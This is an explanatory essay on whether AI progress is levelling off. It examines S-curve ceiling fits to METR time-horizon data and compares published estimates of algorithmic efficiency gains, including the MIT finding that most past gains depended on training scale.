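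Modis judged Microsoft Windows by how often a new version replaced the old one. Windows XP had gone the longest without a successor, and the next two versions were replaced sooner, so he estimated that the technology was 69% to 80% exhausted. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

Simple exponentials can fail just as badly. Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009 and 2015, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within a year after that. The logistic curve predicts the next milestone in 2033, so it has not yet been proved wrong.

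### Measures of AI that can and can't show a ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and no AI system can score more than 100% on it, so scores must level off even if ability keeps rising. Suppose ability grows by one unit a year and a standard logistic formula converts it into the share of questions answered correctly. If the first score is 50%, the next four yearly scores are 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3 even though ability grows steadily.

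*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the mistake illustrated by this example. It compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and takes the fall in gains from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025 as a sign of diminishing returns. Returns may well be diminishing, but these figures can't show it, because gains must shrink as scores approach 100%.

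METR, a research non-profit, uses a measure with no such maximum. It times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It calls this the system's 50% time horizon. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours.

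In METR's January table, time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's later figure is roughly four months. All three rates are much faster than we would see if growth had slowed enough to reveal a ceiling.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the chart as ending with Mythos in May 2026. Time horizons have no maximum in principle, but a given set of tasks can only measure them up to some length, so the point where the chart stops is a limit of the test.

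Nguyen and Fithian also found that multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding means a bend in the curve could come from the choice of units, as it could for Microsoft's revenue.

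The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so harder tests can still separate the best systems after they have nearly perfect scores on the easy ones. But the score has no everyday meaning, as Nguyen and Fithian note. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best score was 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the index shows no slowdown either.

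### Fitting an S-curve to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress may already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but placed the turning point far in the future.

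Since the turning point comes at half the ceiling, this fit implies that horizons will never exceed twice their level in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 214 minutes. Even if the curve had already been that high in June, the ceiling would be only about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the month the paper appeared. The comparison is approximate, because the paper used an older version of METR's tasks, but Mythos has since exceeded that ceiling by even more.

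The way Ge and colleagues fitted the curve helps to explain the early turning point. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so the newest few models largely determined the result. A 20-minute error on a two-hour horizon counts a hundred times as much as a 2-minute error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon, although the second error is far larger in proportion.

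They acknowledge that a direct comparison with METR's curve is unfair because the fitting methods differ. They say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast. New models quickly passed their ceiling, which shows that forecasts of a plateau are fragile too.

Their other model is a small version of Kurzweil's cascade. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. The curve for basic ability has its turning point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning has its turning point on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

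Ge and colleagues also prove that if capability is the product of several S-curves with the same steepness and evenly spaced turning points, it grows exponentially at first. Growth then slows in steps as each component levels off, and ends after the last. With four components, the growth rate falls to about three quarters of its original value once the first has levelled off, then to a half, then to a quarter. METR's doubling times, by contrast, have become shorter since 2024. The two-part model can accommodate this because reasoning arrived late, as a new component. Under that model, continued growth depends on the arrival of another component of similar importance, and Ge and colleagues say that the data can't be used to determine whether one will arrive.

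This version has a mixed record against later models. Horizons grew faster than it predicted even before the curve was due to flatten. METR's original exponential, which doubles every seven months, gives about six and a half hours for February 2026 when started from GPT-5's 214 minutes. Opus 4.6 achieved roughly twice that. The flattening is harder to check because METR's chart ends before July. The Epoch index shows no flattening up to September, but a logistic curve climbs fastest at its turning point, so little slowing would be visible three months later.

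### When to believe a fitted ceiling

A fitted ceiling is credible only if growth has already slowed on a measure with no built-in maximum, and has slowed for long enough that an exponential fits the data clearly worse than a curve with a ceiling. The data should also extend well past the turning point of every curve that fits acceptably, including curves with high ceilings, because fitting programs tend to produce low ceilings.

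The estimated ceiling should also change little when someone refits the curve without the last few points or with new ones. Pearl and Reed's estimate would have failed this test, and so would the June 2025 turning point for AI.

Finally, separate evidence should show what sets the ceiling and why it will stay fixed. For AIDS, the ceiling was set by the limited number of people at risk. For AI, it would have to be set by a limit on chips, power or data that better software could not offset. A fit to past progress can't supply that evidence, because companies were adding chips and improving software at the same time.

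Estimating a ceiling from a growth curve requires growth to have slowed, and AI progress has not yet slowed. The ceiling could still be close, since growth can end abruptly. For now, the curves show only that the ceiling is higher than the level the best systems have reached.

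## Measuring how much less compute the same result needs

AI progress so far has come from both more chips and better software, and growth curves can't show how much came from each. To separate the two, researchers choose a fixed result, such as a test score, and measure how much compute it took to reach it in different years. If the compute needed has halved, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

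Researchers can measure a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an old method's compute would have to grow to match a new method. Suppose an old method scores 60% on a test with 10²² FLOP and would need 10²³ FLOP to score 70%. A new method that scores 70% with 10²² FLOP has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. But if the old method would need 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 70%, the same ten-point improvement is a gain of 100. When extra compute helps the old method very little, a modest improvement in score produces a large compute-equivalent gain.

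### Training to a fixed target

The most direct approach is to train newer designs until they match an old one and compare the compute used. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, rebuilt popular later designs and measured how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image-recognition system of 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute needed fell 44-fold. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) reports that efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which is growth of about 1.7 times a year.

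This method needs no statistical model, because the researchers measure both the accuracy and the compute themselves. However, it covers only one target, which was no longer difficult by 2019, and it becomes very expensive for large language models.

### What compute does not explain

In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted an equation to published results for image classifiers instead of retraining the models. They estimated that the compute needed for the same result had halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho and colleagues then applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

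The fixed result in their study is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as models and training datasets grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. Ho and colleagues added the publication date:

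L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The new constants a and b measure how fast the two sources of error shrink from year to year when model size and dataset size stay fixed.

An error that shrinks over time lowers the loss just as a larger model would. In year Y, a model with N parameters performs as well as a model from the reference year Y₀ with N · e^((a/α)(Y − Y₀)) parameters. This "effective" number of parameters doubles every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and the effective amount of data doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so their growth rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 21 months and effective data every 14 months, effective compute would double every 1/(1/21 + 1/14) = 8.4 months.

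Those two inputs are invented, but 8.4 months is the actual central estimate, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed for a fixed loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

Efficiency in this equation is a residual, the part of the improvement over time that remains after accounting for larger models and datasets. The equation has no term for any particular invention. Economists measure technological progress in the same way, as the growth in output left over after they have accounted for labour and capital. Both methods have the drawback that the residual includes anything else that improved over the period, such as cleaner training text or more careful tuning in the case of AI.

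The effect of the date is also hard to separate from the effect of size, because models grew larger over time. If every model from 2020 had been ten times the size of every model from 2018, we could not tell from the data whether size or better methods had reduced the loss. The estimate therefore depends on exceptions, such as small models that came out late. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of their equation by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Some versions in which the benefit of scale changes over time did almost as well as the one they chose. In those versions, no single efficiency factor applies at every scale.

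The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. In a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the paper's first author, Anson Ho, calls a similar assumption in his own work "clearly false". He reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the assumption could make estimated progress up to nine times faster than true progress, although it could also make the estimate too low.

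Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and modeled how scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, depended on training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress between the first and last periods reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly factor is roughly 3.5.

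The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. After allowing for release date, efficiency also varied among models from the same developer, with the 90th percentile 41 times as efficient as the 10th. These gaps are much wider than a year of shared progress, so an estimate can change a lot depending on which models are chosen.

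### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on a fixed text is a poor guide to skills such as programming, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is an S-shaped function of C − D, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Benchmarks that share some models can be placed on the same scale, just as chess players who have never met can be ranked through common opponents. This stage uses no information about compute or dates.

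To extract efficiency, the researchers then relate capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same training recipe, so better methods can't explain why the larger ones do better. Once k is known, b is the capability left after subtracting the effect of compute.

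The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Matching a year's rise in b with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 a year in total, so on this estimate a little over half of the progress would have happened without any extra compute.

The factor of 6 is very sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The k of 0.20 from LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 4 a year, while the k of 0.12 from LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20. A lower k raises the factor in two ways. Compute explains less of the observed progress, so more of that progress counts as software, and each unit of software progress is also worth more compute. Across the three families, the intervals run from no progress to a factor of 50.

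### The cheapest model yet to reach a given level

The highest estimates come from tracking the least training compute used so far to reach a given capability level. Aaron Scher does this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each of many capability levels, Scher finds the first model to reach it, then the next model to reach it with less training compute, and so on, using models from 2023 to 2025. The slope of a line through these records is the yearly fall in the compute needed.

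The median slope was a factor of 16 a year. An average that he weighted by judgement was about 60 a year, so the compute needed halved every two months. He forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

These trend lines often rest on very few models, and the slope comes out far too steep if the first model used an unusually large amount of compute. xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out about a month apart with similar abilities, but GPT-5 used around five times less training compute. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold fall every month would compound to a 5¹²-fold fall in a year, or about 240 million-fold. In replies to readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher says he prefers the median because outliers such as Grok 3 affect it less. He adds that some steep slopes come from capability levels that don't include those outliers,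 and that his estimates are probably too low because they omit proprietary models whose compute is unknown.

### Falling prices

Training compute is often secret, but prices are public. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, held the benchmark score fixed and measured how quickly the price of achieving it fell between April 2024 and late 2025. Their equation is

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

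where t is time in years and the logit is a transformation that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The yearly fall in price is a factor of e^(−β₂). They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens used, because recent models often charge less per token but write much longer answers. They also left out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score.

For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. For competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of 11.7. These falls were partly due to cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. The factors were then 4.6 for the science questions and 4.7 for mathematics. Dividing by the fall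 in hardware prices left 3.2 for the science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and 3.3 for mathematics.

The choice of models greatly affects this estimate too. If the analysis of science questions includes every open-weight model, not only those that set a new record for price or score, the adjusted factor is 0.85, meaning efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. The trend also varied with performance. In the full sample, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

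This method measures inference compute, which can fall at a different rate from training compute. If developers always increased training text in proportion to model size, training compute would grow with the square of inference compute, so a model that needs a third of the compute to run would need a ninth of the compute to train. In practice, developers often use more training compute to train small models on extra text, so that the models they run need less inference compute.

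### The estimates side by side

Ho's February 2026 essay surveys the published estimates. His own best guess is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. His estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions or reason in steps. Most of the studies he surveys capture post-training poorly, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, had no newer overall estimate in late November 2026.

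The newest attempt to combine the evidence is Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He wants to know how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can perform, so he treats the estimate from inference prices as the main one and pools it with three estimates from training. He finds that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

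| Estimate | Period | Quantity measured | Factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 2012–2019 | Training compute for AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Decade to 2022 | Training compute for fixed accuracy on images | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Training compute for a fixed loss on text | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
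| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Training compute for a fixed level on combined benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 (across model families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Least training compute yet to reach a level | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted mean) | 2–200 (80%, for a forecast of 20) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2024–2025 | Price of a fixed science score, open models, net of hardware | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
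| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 2022–2025 | Training compute for a fixed exam score, shared progress only | 3.5 | – |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Recent years | Training compute including post-training, best guess | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mixed | Pooled estimate, mainly for inference | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

The first three rows cover image classifiers and early language models from before developers began training models to reason in steps. The recent estimates range from 2.5 to 60, but they measure different things, so their average would mean little.

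### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Much of the spread comes from the difference between matching an existing result with less compute and achieving a new one. Mertens and colleagues give an unusually clear example because their dataset contains both. They tracked the smallest model able to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score that a model had first reached by January 2023. The training compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If these falls took the full 26 months to March 2025, the yearly factors are about 6 and about 60, compared with 3.5 for shared progress.

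So the same models can produce estimates of 3.5, 6 or 60, depending on what the researcher counts. The 60 matches MIRI's higher figure, and both come from tracking the model that needed the least compute at each date. That record also tends to improve because more people are trying. If models from the same developer can differ 41-fold in efficiency, a year with many releases will probably include a few unusually efficient ones, even if typical methods have not changed.

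Compute mattered much more at the frontier. The training compute of the best-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to scale. They conclude that frontier progress might slow significantly if compute grew more slowly. The Rosetta Stone estimate is more optimistic, with better software accounting for over half of frontier progress. The two studies use different benchmarks and estimate the effect of compute differently. Mertens and colleagues' data also end in March 2025, when the top-scoring model was GPT-4.5, which was exceptionally large.

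### Distillation and better data

Small models can also catch up through distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% of the compute to train. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, without which the student could not have existed.

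In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, Steven Byrnes argues that distillation explains most of the threefold yearly fall in inference costs. A reader objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it, and that small models should then improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that better teacher models keep lowering the size a student model needs for a fixed result. A student might need 100 billion parameters to reach a certain score with an older teacher, but only 40 billion with a newer one. On this account, inference costs can keep falling as long as the teachers keep improving, and the teachers have improved partly through more compute.

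Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their Rosetta Stone estimate for this reason and still found a factor of 6. Distillation therefore can't explain all of the rapid progress, although developers don't always disclose when they have used it.

Better training data creates a similar problem. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress researchers attribute to better algorithms comes from better data. He suggests that Llama 2, an older model, probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3, but nobody considers that information worth testing for. Developers have replaced raw web pages with text chosen or written to teach useful skills, and they pay heavily for it. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each.

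This may help explain why estimates based on benchmarks are often higher than those based on loss. A model trained on carefully chosen textbooks should do better on exams, but it won't necessarily be much better at predicting an ordinary Wikipedia page. Byrnes therefore thinks better data contributed little to the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found in 2024, but a good deal to progress on benchmarks.

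The line between data and algorithms is not always clear. The reader who doubted the effect of distillation also pointed out that when a program learns by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did, a better algorithm produces better data. Another reader argued that undisclosed algorithmic advances mattered a lot, citing Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021 that matched the scores of two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. The example doesn't settle the argument, but it shows that release dates can be a poor guide to the quality of software, since the oldest model was the most efficient.

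For a cluster of fixed size, whether a gain uses the cluster's own compute matters more than whether it counts as data or algorithms. Experts can write better training examples without using that compute, but training a large teacher model or generating synthetic text takes compute away from other work.

### Prices, hidden compute and double counting

Restricting the price data to open-weight models only partly removes the effect of profit margins, because the companies that run these models may still change what they charge. The effect could be large for closed models. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden drop in price among models that scored between 40% and 60% on the science questions. Open-weight models did not show this drop, which suggests that it came from competition rather than better technology. Broader price figures are even harder to interpret. The cost of running a model as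 good as GPT-3.5 on the exam MMLU fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* warns against comparing this figure directly with the one for AlexNet.

For training, the main difficulty is that leading developers often don't disclose how much compute they use, so researchers have to estimate it. Errors in these estimates matter more over shorter periods. If the estimate for a new model is wrong by a factor of 2, the calculated yearly gain is also wrong by a factor of 2 when the comparison covers one year, but by only about 6% when it covers eleven. Recent estimates use less reliable figures and cover shorter periods, which helps explain why their intervals are so wide.

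Estimates from inside the industry could avoid this problem, but it is often unclear what they include. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some hardware progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It then buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data. If engineers restore it to 60%, they have made a real 1.5-fold gain, but utilisation has only returned to its starting level. Multiplying that 1.5 by the growth in chips would overstate the total.

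Published figures support part of his argument. One reader listed utilisation for large training runs and hardware tests between 2019 and 2025, and it stayed between 30% and 55% with no clear upward trend. Most of the considerable engineering work in those years seems to have gone into keeping utilisation steady as clusters grew. These figures are higher than the 20% that Dan Fu of Together AI gives for leading training runs, which would leave less room for improvement.

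Byrnes admits that he has no experience training language models and that Amodei knows far more about it. His stronger objection is that the claimed gains are implausibly large, since a factor of 4 a year would compound to about 16,000 over seven years. Several readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that progress could have been slower in the past.

Ho raises the same doubt about his own guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, although their designs are not that different. Better data could account for some of the gap. Some of the measured gain may also have depended on the growth in compute itself, because individual inventions reproduce only a small part of it when researchers test them with little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*,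 Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small scale, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

### From a halving time to a five-year gain

If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every h months, efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year and 2^(60/h) over five years. At the low end of the table, the 16-month halving time for AlexNet gives 2^0.75, or 1.7, a year and 2^3.75, or about 13, over five years. At the high end, MIRI's factor of 60 a year corresponds to a halving time of about two months and gives 60⁵, or nearly 800 million, over five years.

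The more recent overall estimates still vary widely. Tadepalli's factor of 2.5 a year gives a gain of about 100 over five years, while Ho's factor of 10 gives 100,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the learning efficiency of language models and that of people also differ by a factor of roughly 100,000. Software would close that gap in five years at Ho's rate and in twelve to thirteen years at Tadepalli's.

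The factor of 60 is the least suitable estimate for predicting growth on a cluster with a fixed number of chips, because it describes small models matching results that larger ones had already achieved. The lower estimates are more relevant, but researchers also measured those while the industry was adding chips every year.

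## Checking whether the gains survive when compute stops growing

The training compute of notable AI models grew about fourfold a year while these efficiency gains occurred, so nobody has observed how fast efficiency improves when the industry's compute stays the same. The argument that efficiency gains can keep AI capability growing despite resource limits depends on those gains continuing when compute stops growing.

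Efficiency gains might not survive when compute stops growing, because some methods work better the more compute they have. These methods bring scale-dependent gains, which grow with the size of the training run. A developer who adopts such a method and keeps adding compute will see efficiency rise for years without inventing anything else, but the rise will stop when compute stops growing.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out how much past progress was of this kind. The team, based mainly at MIT, measured the efficiency gains from the best-known inventions of 2012 to 2023 and checked whether they together accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

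### Taking a modern model apart

Their first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace part of a system to see how much worse it performs. They started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. (The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models.) They replaced one modern component at a time with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

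| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer formula for each artificial neuron's output (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of representing word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW, not plain SGD) | 1.67 |
| Newer schedule for the size of each adjustment | Under 1.05 |

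None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing a single component therefore tends to exaggerate its value.

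They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can relate all the tokens in a passage to one another directly. At this small scale, switching from the LSTM to the modern transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

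Three other kinds of improvement were hard to test on such small models, so the team took rough values from other studies. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, raise efficiency by a factor of up to 2, better ways of splitting text into tokens by about 1.6, and better training data by up to 3. Multiplying these factors by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

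### A gain that grows with compute

To see what happens at larger scales, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs ranging from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each design, they then fitted a line to the best loss achieved at each level of compute.

Modern transformers and transformers with older components improved at almost the same rate, so the gap between them stayed roughly constant, as did the gap between the AdamW and SGD optimizers. But LSTMs improved more slowly than transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, which takes more compute for both.

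An example with round numbers shows why the gap widens. The team put the part of the loss that never disappears at 1.9. Suppose the rest is proportional to F^(−0.075) for an old method and F^(−0.10) for a new one, where F is training compute in units of 10¹² FLOP, and the two methods do equally well at F = 1. To match the new method at compute F, the old method needs compute F^(0.10/0.075), or F^(4/3). The gain is the ratio of the two amounts, F^(1/3), which grows with F.

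| Compute of the new method (FLOP) | Compute the old method needs (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 100 |
| 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |

Every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. If both methods had the same exponent and the new one started from a lower loss, the gain would be the same in every row. The exponents are invented, but the first version of the MIT paper gives a similar figure, 0.094, for the transformer.

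A freeze on compute preserves a scale-dependent improvement but stops it from growing. For example, if a cluster always trains its models with 10¹⁸ FLOP, switching to the new method makes it permanently 100 times as efficient, but the gain never reaches 1,000 times.

### Dividing compute between model size and data

The second scale-dependent improvement was a corrected rule of thumb for dividing training compute between model size and amount of text. With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, so a developer with a hundred times as much compute should use ten times as many parameters and tokens. Their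 advice became known as Chinchilla scaling, after one of their models.

Later studies traced the difference to several problems with the earlier experiments, which used small models and did not count all the parameters. If a developer keeps following the wrong rule as compute grows, model size and the amount of training text get further out of proportion.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this loss in efficiency without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla rule is correct and that developers used to follow Kaplan's. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan tested, but they diverge at larger ones. Switching to the Chinchilla rule improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the compute levels of 2023, and by a factor of less than 10 across most of the range developers use today. The team concedes that nobody knows which rule many older models followed, so the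 real gain may have been smaller.

### Extending the lines to 2023

The team then extended its fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352, and the correction to the scaling rule improved it by a factor of 3.7. Gains that don't depend on scale, including mixture-of-experts designs, contributed another factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360.

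Since the gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the total into doublings. A factor of 3,360 is 11.7 doublings, of which 10.3 came from the two scale-dependent changes. Those 10.3 doublings are the 88% of the logarithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent improvements.

A factor of 3,360 is still about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data and tokenisation, which the 3,360 leaves out, could explain much of the gap. There may also be no gap, since the true total could be as low as about 2,400 if Whitfill is right that the original estimate was up to nine times too high.

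The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave 6,930 instead of 3,360. Almost all of the difference comes from the switch to transformers, for which the first version gave 725. The newer version includes larger LSTMs, with up to 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million. In the new fit, the gap between LSTMs and transformers is slightly larger at small scale (7.9 instead of 6.3) but smaller at the scale of 2017 (77 instead of 91). The two lines therefore diverge more slowly than in the first version, and the difference between the versions grows the further the lines are extended.

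The lines have to be extended far beyond the experiments to reach the 2023 level of compute. The largest transformers tested used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 65,000 times less than that level. The LSTM line has to be extended even further. If 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute, as the published factors seem to imply, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, while the largest LSTM in the study used around 10¹⁷.

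Over such distances, small changes in slope matter. If the old method's exponent in the example with round numbers were 0.080 instead of 0.075, and the gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP stayed the same, the gain at 10²² FLOP would be 2.6 times smaller. Gundlach and colleagues admit that more careful tuning could improve the LSTMs, and that they found very little published work on how LSTMs scale. Some earlier studies found that changing a model's design hardly affects the exponent, although one study of speech recognition found the same advantage for transformers.

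The figure of 3,360 is therefore only a rough guide. The evidence that the gain depends on scale is much stronger, because the gap grew from 7.9 to 29 within the range the team tested. They also report that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the logarithmic gain across the assumptions they tried.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on which older model is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer builds a new model every year with the same software, a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, and increases only the training compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that these models would appear to become 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM. Compared with a transformer without mixture-of-experts, they would always be twice as efficient, so the growth rate would be zero.

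Both calculations are correct. In the example above, the gain over the old method is F^(1/3). If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the trend the team used, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^(1/3), or about 60% a year, close to the paper's 63%. If compute stops growing, the gain stops growing too. The developer never improved the software, so the whole apparent improvement came from using the same method at larger scales.

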